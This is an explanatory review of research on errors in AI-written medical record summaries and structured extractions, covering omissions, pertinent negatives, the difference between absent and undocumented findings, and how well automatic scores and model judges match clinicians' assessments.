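Clinicians who review AI summaries of medical records usually find more missing information than invented information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried a summary tool built into the hospital's records software. In written comments on 147 narrative summaries, they pointed out missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information five times. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised.

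Another 27 comments were about the limit on how much text the tool could take in, which in one case restricted the summary to two notes. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including both the notes and the summary. Newer models accept far more text, so this cause of omissions should now be rare. The limit doesn't explain the omission of the kidney transplant, which was in the text given to the model.

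The physicians chose what to comment on, and nobody checked every summary line by line. A physician who hadn't read the notes could not have known that something was missing, so the true number of omissions was probably higher than 46.

The gap was much narrower in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries had an omission and 42% had a hallucination. The study's list of individual errors has 64 omissions and 48 hallucinations. In 15 of the hallucinations, the model had filled in words the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy, which wouldn't happen with a record that had nothing blacked out. Without those 15, omissions outnumber hallucinations by almost two to one.

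The omissions in that study also had more potential for harm on average, scoring 0.67 out of 7 against 0.42 for hallucinations. Two of the three errors that could have caused permanent harm were omissions. One summary left out that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out a patient's eye pressure reading. The worst error, however, was a hallucination that attributed a migraine patient's vertigo to a stroke. A single emergency physician assigned all the scores. In drafted visit notes, Asgari and colleagues found that a larger share of hallucinations than of omissions were major, so it isn't clear which type of error is worse on average. The evidence that omissions are more common is stronger. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-drafted visit notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors, and their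 own tests show that model judges detect omissions little better than chance.

Clear writing can hide an omission. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, had models summarise a day of home-sensor readings from people with dementia. Another model graded one small model's summaries 4 out of 5 for clarity, but they reported none of the abnormal readings. Sensor data differ from medical records, but a fluent chart summary could mislead a reader in the same way.

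### When leaving something out is an error

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing information. In the emergency department study, the notes typically had about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries had 235.

Even telling whether something is missing can be hard, because medical notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their test notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove single facts completely, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If the instruction to stop apixaban isn't in the medication list, a reviewer has to check the rest of the output before calling it missing.

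The emergency department study counted as an omission anything that a reviewer considered relevant and could not find in the summary, so the count depended on the reviewers' judgement. One reviewer listed a missing urine test that was positive for cocaine but added that it was "not extremely relevant". It counted as one omission, as did the missing stroke alert.

Before the reviewers settled their differences, they agreed on 91.9% of judgements about omissions, compared with 93.6% for hallucinations and 95.8% for inaccuracies. All three figures are high partly because most parts of most summaries had no error, and reviewers can easily agree about those. The researchers attribute the lower figure for omissions to the subjective choice of which details belong in a summary.

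Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the readers' work. Six of the physicians in the San Diego study worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care, and the tool used the same prompt for all of them. Kahl and colleagues think the shared prompt caused some of the omissions, because the two specialties look for different things in a chart.

Written criteria can reduce the disagreement. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of details, chance-corrected agreement was 0.18. With a written rubric it was 0.66, although the team had also changed one of the models and the set of details. Two clinicians later used the rubric on other findings. Their grades matched those from the rubric's original application in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

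### Learning relevance from old summaries

Instead of writing down what is relevant, a hospital could learn it from the summaries that its doctors have already written. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried this with 5,000 internal medicine admissions. They used the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary in which a doctor recounts what happened during the stay. OmitEHR works as follows:

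1. A program splits the notes from each admission into sentences, about 580 per admission.
2. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence with the doctor's summary. It labels the sentence as directly included (5.9% of all sentences), indirectly related (30.5%) or not related (63.5%).
3. A much smaller model trains on these labels until it can predict, from the notes alone, which sentences a doctor's summary would reflect.
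4. For a new patient, the trained model ranks all the sentences by predicted relevance and keeps the top 100.
5. A large language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100.
6. The sentences that it doesn't cover become candidate omissions, with the most relevant first.

CARE, which also flags possible omissions, has a language model judge the importance of every source sentence each time it checks a summary. OmitEHR does most of that work once, during training. Checking a summary then takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model judge every sentence.

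To find out whether the candidates were real omissions, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 admissions. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system in which a language model judged importance. They didn't know which system had produced which list.

| | OmitEHR | Language model judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
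| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The advantage is large, especially on omissions that both clinicians confirmed. But the 5.64 figure doesn't measure how many omissions a typical summary contains. It could be too low, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates from each system and nobody searched the full records for others. It could also be too high, because each candidate was a sentence and the program removed only exact duplicates, so two sentences about the same event may have counted as two omissions.

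The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate that included what the summary left out about it. This may have encouraged them to confirm candidates. The team could have tested for this by mixing in sentences that the summary already covered or that were plainly trivial, but didn't. Since both systems' candidates came with explanations, the comparison between them is more reliable than either total.

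Even with the full record in front of them, the clinicians disagreed on 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.43. When a clinician rejected a candidate, the usual reason was that it wasn't important enough, which was the reason for 146 of the 179 candidates that at least one of them rejected. The summary already covered only 66 of them, in at least one clinician's view. (Some candidates had both reasons.)

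### What OmitEHR inherits

OmitEHR learns what doctors have written, which may differ from what they should have written. If doctors at a hospital seldom mention a certain kind of finding in their summaries, the trained model will rank it low, and OmitEHR won't flag an AI summary that leaves it out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' summaries may not contain everything important.

There is some evidence of such gaps. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers found a significant omission in a clinician's summary. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 53 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. All 53 notes had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades. Some of those facts were probably trivial, since a good note doesn't repeat the whole conversation.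 But the models graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies as critical.

Negative findings are particularly at risk. The labelling rubric's example of an unrelated sentence is "All other systems reviewed and are negative." Doctors often use this phrase to end a review of systems, in which they ask about symptoms in one part of the body after another. Discarding that sentence is reasonable because it doesn't name a single symptom, but GPT-5-mini was instructed to give the lowest label even to a true and important sentence if it doesn't support a specific claim in the doctor's summary. "No coughing up of blood" would therefore count as unrelated whenever the summary had no related statement, even if it had helped to rule out a clot. Lin and colleagues give no separate results for negative findings, so the size of this problem is unknown.

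### What a pertinent negative does

A pertinent negative makes a possible diagnosis less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 breathless patients have a CT scan and 200 of them have a pulmonary embolism. The scan misses the clot in 10 of the 200 and correctly shows no clot in 760 of the other 800. Only 10 of the 770 patients with a negative scan have a clot, so a negative scan lowers the chance from 20% to 1.3%. A doctor who reads "no pulmonary embolism on CT" can look for another cause of the breathlessness. If the summary omits that line, the next doctor would again estimate the chance at 20% and may order a second scan, which adds radiation and delay.

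Some decisions depend on several negative findings. Emergency doctors use the PERC rule to decide whether a patient at low risk of pulmonary embolism can go without tests for it. The patient must meet all eight criteria, which include no coughing up of blood, no oestrogen use, no earlier clot and no recent surgery. If the record confirms seven and doesn't mention coughing up blood, the doctor still has to ask.

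In the emergency department study, GPT-4 omitted one patient's oestrogen use and another's known pulmonary embolism. A reader who assumed that anything unmentioned was absent would have wrongly marked a PERC criterion as met for each patient.

Six of the 64 omissions in that study were of pertinent negatives, including the absence of fever, a normal abdominal examination and negative troponins. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so a normal level in a patient with chest pain is evidence against a heart attack. Without that result, the patient's family doctor can't tell whether the test was normal or never done. The true number of missing negatives may have been higher, because the review form had a heading for "positive examination findings" but none for negative ones.

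### Four states of a finding

A finding can have four states in a record:

| State | Example | What the reader knows | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "CT: pulmonary embolism" | The scan showed a clot. | Treat it. |
| Absent | "CT: no pulmonary embolism" | The scan showed no clot. | Look for another cause. |
| Uncertain | "Small embolism cannot be excluded" | The scan did not settle the question. | Repeat the scan or try another test. |
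| Not documented | No mention of a clot or a scan | The record gives no answer. | Find out whether anyone looked. |

The schema for the synthetic note has no value for the third row and would need "uncertain" as a fourth option.

A negative finding also applies only to what the writer examined. OmitEHR's labelling instructions include the example of a radiology report that records no complications of the scan. An extraction could wrongly record this as "complications: absent" for the entire hospital stay, even though the patient might have had several complications during that time.

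A model that confuses "absent" with "not documented" can enter "not documented" for a recorded negative, which is an omission, or "absent" for something nobody recorded, which is a hallucination. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, reports an example of the second error. The model's output included a statement that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note didn't mention hydration. A health worker who believed this might not have checked for dehydration. That system gave advice rather than extracting data, but a model filling in a "dehydration" field could make the same mistake.

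### One hundred reports

An ordinary accuracy score can miss this mistake entirely. Suppose a hospital extracts one finding from 100 reports. The finding is present in 10 and explicitly absent in 30, and the other 60 don't mention it. For simplicity, none are uncertain. One program writes "absent" whenever a report doesn't mention the finding, and another writes "not documented" whenever a report records that it was absent:

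| | Reports | Program that overuses "absent" | Program that overuses "not documented" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 10 | present | present |
| Finding absent | 30 | absent | not documented (wrong) |
| Finding not mentioned | 60 | absent (wrong) | not documented |
| Accuracy on present against not present | | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on three states | | 40% | 70% |

If the hospital only checks whether each program correctly identified the 10 positive reports, both score 100%. When all three states are scored, the first program is 40% accurate, and two-thirds of its "absent" entries have no support in the record. The second is 70% accurate but loses every negative finding. Balanced accuracy is 67% for both, because each program gets two states completely right and one completely wrong. The hospital has to look at the results for each state to tell the two errors apart.

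The difference also affects research. An investigator using the first program's data would conclude that 10% of patients have the finding. Among the 40 reports that mention the finding, 25% record it as present. The real figure for all patients could be anything from 10%, if none of the 60 other patients has it, to 70%, if all of them do. It is probably nearer the lower end, because doctors are more likely to record a problem than its absence. But the investigator would have no reason to suspect from the first program's data that 60 of the 90 negatives were assumptions.

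### How often models confuse absent and not documented

The clearest evidence from field extraction comes from Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1, which hospitals can run on their own computers, to extract data from 947 Dutch reports on memory clinic patients. Medical students had annotated the reports, with separate answers for "missing" and "absent".

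Most of the model's errors were confusions between those two answers. To see how much this mattered, the team recalculated balanced accuracy with "missing" counted as negative:

| Finding | Reports labelled "missing" | "Missing" kept separate | "Missing" counted as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarcts in the cerebellum | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Splinter infarcts | 55% | 86% | 100% |
| Any brain infarct | 43% | 88% | 97% |
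| Microbleeds | 39% | 94% | 99% |

An infarct is an area of tissue that has died from lack of blood, and "splinter" is a local Dutch term for small, streak-like ones. The increase was up to 14 percentage points. With the two answers merged, the model made almost no mistakes about splinter infarcts, so nearly all of its earlier errors must have been about whether the radiologist had ruled them out or just hadn't mentioned them. The model's performance on brain shrinkage hardly changed, even though at least a quarter of the reports gave no shrinkage score.

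Some of the errors were the annotator's rather than the model's. In one case, the radiologist wrote that there were no indications of past infarcts. The annotator entered "missing" and the model entered "absent", which matches the report better. In another case, the report didn't mention infarcts, but the model still entered "absent". The published analysis doesn't show how many errors were of each kind, so the 14 points overstate the model's share by an unknown amount.

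A third report shows that information can be lost even when the annotator and the model agree. The radiologist wrote that microbleeds could not be assessed because the scan lacked the necessary type of image. Both the annotator and the model entered "missing", so the extraction counted as correct. But a doctor who sees "missing" may assume that the scan was adequate and the radiologist found nothing worth reporting, when the patient would need another scan to check for microbleeds.

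With instructions alone, balanced accuracy was 69% for infarcts in the cerebellum and 66% for splinter infarcts. Adding three similar reports with their correct annotations to the prompt raised these figures to the 85% and 86% in the table.

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, found the same weak point in a different way. His audit compared three prompts that asked for the same information: one in ordinary prose, one that required quotations first and one in the form of a questionnaire. The models filled in 17 fields (such as cognitive impairment and kidney injury) from American discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented".

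Changing the wording of the prompt produced 24,523 disagreements across 6,500 summaries. Of these, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The models therefore rarely reversed a finding, but they often changed their answer about whether the record mentioned it.

A larger model was no more consistent than a small one when it had to identify whether a finding was present and also distinguish a recorded negative from no mention. On a sample of 1,500 summaries, the median agreement between prompts, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for a small version of GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for the full version. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the figures rose to 0.81 and 0.91, so the full model was more consistent about presence alone.

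These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because no person checked the answers. Three prompts could produce the same wrong answer. Merging any two answers also removes some disagreements. Still, a hospital that rewrites its prompt or changes its model should expect many entries to move between "no" and "not documented" even though the patients' records are the same. Murin suggests a separate field for what the record documents, so that a model answers one question at a time.

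### What the confusion does to a risk score

Neither study examined how the errors affected decisions. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, did so with six scores that doctors use in emergency care. One of them, the HEART score, estimates the risk to a patient with chest pain. A score of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high.

Suppose a note supports two points on a risk score but omits the troponin result, which can add up to two more. The total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, so the missing result determines whether the patient is at low or moderate risk. A program that treats the missing result as normal would put the total at 2 and classify the patient as low-risk. The omission wouldn't matter if the rest of the score were 0, because the total could be no higher than 2, which is still low-risk.

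Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, built a system on this principle. A language model extracts each input as present, absent or unknown. An ordinary program then calculates the lowest and highest possible scores, and prompts the doctor for an unknown input only if its value could change the risk category.

On 1,200 artificial cases, with a simulated doctor answering the questions, this system chose the right category 99.4% of the time. When the program instead treated missing inputs as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it placed 8.5% of patients in a category below their true risk. It also asked fewer questions, 0.21 per case instead of 0.92, which is attractive for a busy department. But it did so largely by choosing a category before the available facts had settled it, which happened in 40% of cases.

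The 8.5% depends on how the cases were made. Half were designed so that the note lacked enough information to determine the category. That proportion may not be far from reality, since only 52% of 584 published case reports of real patients contained enough information, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports. Case reports differ from routine hospital notes, so these figures may not apply to an ordinary emergency department.

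The study also shows why it is safer to label an absent finding "unknown" than to label an unknown one "absent". Qwen3.5-9B, one of the extraction models, labelled 17% of the negative findings in the artificial notes "unknown". The program could then ask about them, although the questions would be unnecessary. If the model had instead labelled unknown findings "absent", nothing would have prompted the program to ask.

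### When no mention means no

Treating "not documented" as "absent" is reasonable when the writer would have looked for the finding and recorded it if it were present. For example, a radiologist who reads a brain scan for a memory clinic will normally look for infarcts and report any that are there, so if the report doesn't mention them, there probably weren't any. The assumption is much weaker for coughing up blood in a note about a sprained ankle, because the doctor had no reason to ask about it.

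Researchers who accept that assumption can still store the two states separately and merge them later with one line of code. If the states are stored merged, separating them means going back to the notes. Mouheb and colleagues kept "missing" separate for their main results and merged it only to test how much this changed the results.

### Too many negatives

Leaving out a negative finding can be dangerous, but including them all makes "no pulmonary embolism" harder to find among no rash, no joint pain, no hearing loss and 30 other absent symptoms. The San Diego physicians complained about irrelevant information 17 times and excessive length six times. One summary for a patient having a colonoscopy listed her hay fever, bunions and chickenpox.

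Extra text can cause omissions. Kahl and colleagues cite research showing that notes grew 60% longer over a decade. In their own study, long notes used up the tool's token limit, so it left out other notes. This is less of a problem for models with higher limits, but human readers still have limited time.

Routine negatives can also be less reliable than specific ones. A doctor who writes "not coughing up blood" about a patient with a suspected clot has probably asked about it, but one who inserts "all other systems negative" with one click may not have asked about every symptom it covers. Copying that phrase into 20 separate "absent" fields would make it look as if the patient had answered 20 questions.

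Vera Zúñiga's test for missing inputs can also be used to choose which negatives belong in a summary, by including those where the opposite finding would change what the reader does next. For a patient with chest pain, the summary would include "negative troponins" but not "no joint pain", though a rheumatologist might need only the second. The test can exclude a lot, even among inputs that doctors consider important. The six risk scores consist entirely of such inputs, but when a program asked about every missing one, 48% of its questions could not have changed the risk category.

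Forms don't have to be as selective as prose. A database can store 200 negative findings without slowing anyone down, and the screen can show an emergency doctor only those that matter for chest pain. Readers of a prose summary see only the negatives it includes, so whoever designs the prompt has to decide which ones they need. If the designer chooses wrongly, a link to the full list of fields would at least let readers check whether a finding missing from the summary was recorded as absent or not documented at all.

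## Do automatic scores and model judges agree with clinicians?

To find what a summary left out, a reviewer has to check it against the patient's record. A hospital that produces thousands of extractions a day can't assign a clinician to each, but it can run a scoring program on all of them. Whether the program can replace the clinician depends on how closely its scores match clinicians' judgements. Nearly all the evidence on this question also comes from narrative text, not from field extraction.

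### Scores based on wording

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, had GPT-4 summarise radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes. Ten physicians compared its summaries with those by medical experts, without knowing which was which. They judged which was more complete, contained less false information and was more concise, giving 1,500 ratings on each criterion.

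The team also measured how similar each GPT-4 summary was to the expert's, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore, BLEU (which counts shared runs of one to four words) and MEDCON (which compares the medical concepts in the two texts). BLEU correlated best with the physicians' ratings of completeness, while BERTScore and MEDCON correlated best with their ratings of correctness. Even these correlations were only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking.

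The team calculated the 0.2 from the size of each physician's preference and ignored its direction, so a summary much better than the expert's counted the same as one much worse. The figure therefore doesn't mean that higher-scoring summaries were slightly better. Physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in 19%, so a difference from the expert's version was more often an improvement than a fault. In one case the expert had listed a urinary tract infection by mistake, so a model that correctly left it out would have matched the expert's summary less closely.

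*Clinical Text Summarization*, another 2023 version of the paper, suggests using word-overlap scores for completeness and BERTScore or MEDCON for correctness when no person can review the output. With correlations of 0.2, none of these scores would help a hospital much in judging a particular summary.

Other early studies also found that automatic scores correlated weakly with human judgements. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared automatic scores with the share of each sentence that human reviewers had marked as wrong, unsupported or incomplete. The best average correlation was 0.46, for scores that used only a short, relevant part of the record. Scores that used the whole record varied widely, and one correlated at −0.17. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023)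 found that most scores for summaries of medical studies had little or no correlation with human judgements, including judgements of whether a summary gave the correct direction of a treatment's effect. ROUGE and BERTScore did correlate with each other, at 0.75, so agreement between two automatic scores is poor evidence that either is right.

Even a high correlation can be misleading. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes scores that correlated well with human ratings on general text but failed to detect summaries in which every person's name was wrong. It also reports that ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgement falls to almost zero among systems with similar scores. A hospital choosing between two good products would be comparing such systems.

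### How a model judge works

Methods for evaluating AI-written notes have multiplied since then, and Dahlberg and colleagues published a systematic review and benchmark of them in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in July 2026. One of the most widely used is the model judge, a language model that receives the source record, the output to be evaluated and instructions such as "Rate completeness from 1 to 5" or "Does the record support this sentence?" It returns a score or a verdict, often with a reason.

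A model judge doesn't need a reference answer and can recognise that "CT negative for PE" and "no pulmonary embolism on CT" mean the same thing. Simple judges are also cheap, costing Fox and colleagues $0.004 to $0.035 per note, whereas physicians typically took about ten minutes to rate a summary on PDSQI-9, the nine-item form for summaries of several notes.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes a model judge that fills in PDSQI-9. According to *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade-press account of the published study, the judges' ratings agreed with clinicians'. Combining several judges did not beat the best single one. The agreement is encouraging for routine comparisons, but human reviewers agreed poorly on PDSQI-9's "Useful" item, so a close match on the whole form doesn't show that a model judge can rate usefulness accurately.

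Model judges may do better on small, specific questions. *MAPLE* (2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on 2,688 yes-or-no decisions about 160 medical summaries. The annotators agreed with one another on 91.7% of the decisions, and all the scores calculated from the judge's decisions correlated strongly with those calculated from the annotators'. Because both sets of scores used the same questions and formulas, the result shows only that a model can answer such questions much as people do. It does not show that the scores measure what a doctor wants from a summary.

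### Judges and radiologists

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, found that agreement between model judges and radiologists depended heavily on the criterion. They used 180 AI summaries of records from 30 patients in Moscow who had an abdominal CT scan. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, agreed on a score for each summary. Six mid-sized models then rated the same summaries.

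The paper reports agreement as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 but is easy to misread. With only two sets of ratings, one from the judge and one from the radiologists, a W of 0.5 means no correlation at all:

- correlation = 2W − 1

The paper's significance marks fit this reading, since they mostly begin at a W of about 0.59, the threshold for two raters and 180 summaries.

| Criterion | W across the six judges | Equivalent correlation |
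|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| Completeness | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Redundancy | 0.45 to 0.64 | −0.10 to 0.28 |
| Hallucinations | 0.37 to 0.55 | −0.26 to 0.10 |

The judges' verdicts on hallucinations had almost no relation to the radiologists'. One judge missed an invented statement that a patient abused alcohol. Another flagged a chest X-ray as invented although it was in the record. A judge also rejected "non-small cell lung cancer" as unsupported, citing only the record's general code for lung cancer, although the record also specified squamous cell carcinoma, a type of non-small cell lung cancer.

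Part of the disagreement on hallucinations may come from the rating form. On its scale, 1 means the summary contains unsupported information, yet the model rated highest for relevance also had the highest average hallucination rating, 0.90. If some raters reversed the scale, the true agreement would be better than the table shows. The judges were also small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. A larger model may do better, though in the CARE study GPT-5 flagged only about half of the sentences that clinicians considered hallucinated in one set of visit notes.

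Scores also changed with the rating scale. One judge gave the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7 for completeness, but only 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults each time. For all six judges, overall agreement was highest, or tied for highest, when the prompt described only the two ends of the scale, so describing every point did not help.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

Completeness was among the criteria on which the model judges did best in the Moscow study, which seems to conflict with the finding by Fox and colleagues that judges detect omissions little better than chance. But the Moscow summaries differed widely in completeness, with radiologists' average scores ranging from 2.30 out of 5 for one model to 3.93 for another. A judge can rank a summary that omits half the record below a thorough one and still fail to notice that a single allergy is missing.

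To test single errors in visit notes, Fox and colleagues listed the facts in each consultation transcript and prepared a clean note that contained them. They then made flawed copies with one error each. This produced 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. They used 495 pairs for the main tests.

The team built eight simple judges that varied in whether they checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether they gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the program ran them once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

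Hospitals have a harder task because they have no clean version of a note to compare it with. The best of the eight judges, when limited to false alarms on at most 10% of clean notes, flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes. Two others flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes.

The judges probably detect omissions less well than additions because they can check an added statement against the transcript, but an omission gives them no words to look up. Rewording the prompt, asking repeatedly and optimising the prompt with software did not make the judges usable. Allowing one of them to reason at length raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also got better at detecting added content, so the gap didn't close.

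### Turning omissions into questions

What did help was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions. For the synthetic note, one of them would be "Does the extraction say when to stop apixaban?" Fox and colleagues' pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model that hasn't seen the note lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second check removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
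3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. A program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

How the verdicts on individual facts are combined matters as much as the list of facts. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the average. On held-out notes, flagging by average caught 7.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.1% of clean notes. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

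The second method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check each one before giving a score. The model is allowed to reason at length. The program flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

| Method | Picks out added or altered content | Picks out omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
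| Four-step pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline and costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45. But it returns only a number, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer knows where to look. The pipeline is poor at detecting additions because an invented fact doesn't remove any listed fact. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a second judge for hallucinations.

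Both methods miss most omissions. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, then at the rates in the table the pipeline would flag 49 of those notes and 22 complete ones. Of the 929 notes it passed, 151 (16%) would still have an omission, compared with 20% of all notes before the check. With the single prompt, that share would be about 14%. The flags are useful for choosing which notes to review first, but the lack of a flag is little reason to skip a note.

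Both methods did worst when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. A judge could reasonably pass a note that still contains the fact. But the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so a doctor who checked only the allergy section, for example, might miss an allergy.

The results also depend on the judge model. The main tests used a GPT model without extended reasoning. A Gemini model given one of the simple prompts flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of clean notes, close to the pipeline's performance. The Gemini model still detected additions far better than omissions.

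The cut-offs also did not transfer to real products. On 261 notes from three commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which a panel had verified no error. The panel may have missed errors in some of those notes, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower. With a new cut-off, the prompt caught 32.2% of omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. A hospital would therefore have to set the cut-off using its own notes.

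Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the authors designed the pipeline themselves. Fox was also the physician who reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline each time. Fox did not know which method had given which verdict, but no clinician outside the team has reviewed the judges' output. The general finding has some independent support from DeLucia and colleagues (2026), cited in the paper, who found that judges did little better than chance at assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete.

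### Errors in the answer key

Fox and colleagues built their own clean notes because the existing ones were unreliable. The 53 clinician-written notes all had material discrepancies with their transcripts, and so did all 45 notes they audited from a second public dataset, ACI-Bench. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in the first dataset and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

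Language models counted the errors and applied a stricter standard than most doctors would, so the true number of harmful errors is probably much lower. But a score based on similarity to these notes still penalises a model for keeping a doctor's "I think" that the reference note left out. Van Veen and colleagues used ACI-Bench notes as references when comparing models, so some of the differences they measured may reflect how closely each model matched the mistakes in those notes.

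### Low marks for leaving out a name

A model judge can follow its instructions and still produce a misleading score. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, a team at the health app company Careology used a Mistral model to judge 103 summaries of data that patients had entered in its app. Completeness varied more than any other score and fell to 0 for some summaries. The team read all the low-scoring summaries and found that they had scored low mainly because they gave the patient's name only in the first sentence, when the prompt required it in every sentence. The scores had suggested that the summaries lacked important clinical information.

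The same judge marked down a summary for giving the date of a patient's completed assessment as "Nov 21st" when the data gave "Nov 21st, 2025". Neither fault would normally matter to a doctor. A team that looked only at the averages might have tried to add clinical detail, when the right fix was either to repeat a name more often or to improve the prompt.

The clinicians' ratings had a similar problem. Some low ratings for "dosing errors" concerned medication information that the summarising model had never received. This matters to the reader, but a better summary couldn't fix it. With either kind of reviewer, someone has to read the reasons for a low score before deciding what to change.

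### An added diagnosis that scores did not detect

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether automatic scores would detect a specific error. They used a model to insert an unsupported possible diagnosis into patients' hospital records, with wording such as "cannot be excluded". Another model then summarised each altered record and a matching record without the diagnosis. The added diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the other summary in 24.6% of pairs when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated.

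The overall scores hardly changed. For the related diagnoses, ROUGE-L changed by an average of 0.02 percentage points and BERTScore by 0.05. A model judge's accuracy rating fell by 0.12 on a scale of 1 to 5, a drop that could have been due to chance.

These averages cover all the summaries, but only about a quarter of them included the erroneous diagnosis. If that quarter accounts for the whole fall in accuracy, the judge's score fell by about half a point per affected summary (0.12 ÷ 0.246 ≈ 0.49). The judge may therefore have penalized the error, but a hospital monitoring the average could easily miss it. For ROUGE-L, even the largest fall consistent with the data would be less than one percentage point per affected summary.

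Asking a model specifically whether each summary mentioned the added diagnosis worked much better. Its answers led to the same conclusion as a clinician's in 22 of 24 pairs. It found all ten cases that the clinician found, plus two more. But this check requires naming the diagnosis to look for, which nobody would know in advance in ordinary use.

The clinician also judged whether each of the 24 inserted diagnoses was supported, which the model had not done, and found that only 14 were unsupported. Most of the other ten were reasonable given the patient's record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

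### What a hospital can automate

The evidence supports automating narrow questions with checkable answers, as long as clinicians choose the questions and check a sample of the results.

| Judgement | What a program can do | What still needs a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Is a date, code or yes-or-no field correct? | Compare it with the reference standard | Write and correct the reference standard |
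| Does the record support this statement? | Have a model judge flag doubtful statements | Check flagged statements and a sample of the rest |
| Is a particular fact in the output? | Have a model judge look for it | Decide which facts belong on the list |
| Is anything important missing? | Suggest which outputs to review first | Compare the output with the record |
| Is one system better than another? | Rule out systems that are clearly worse | Compare the close contenders |
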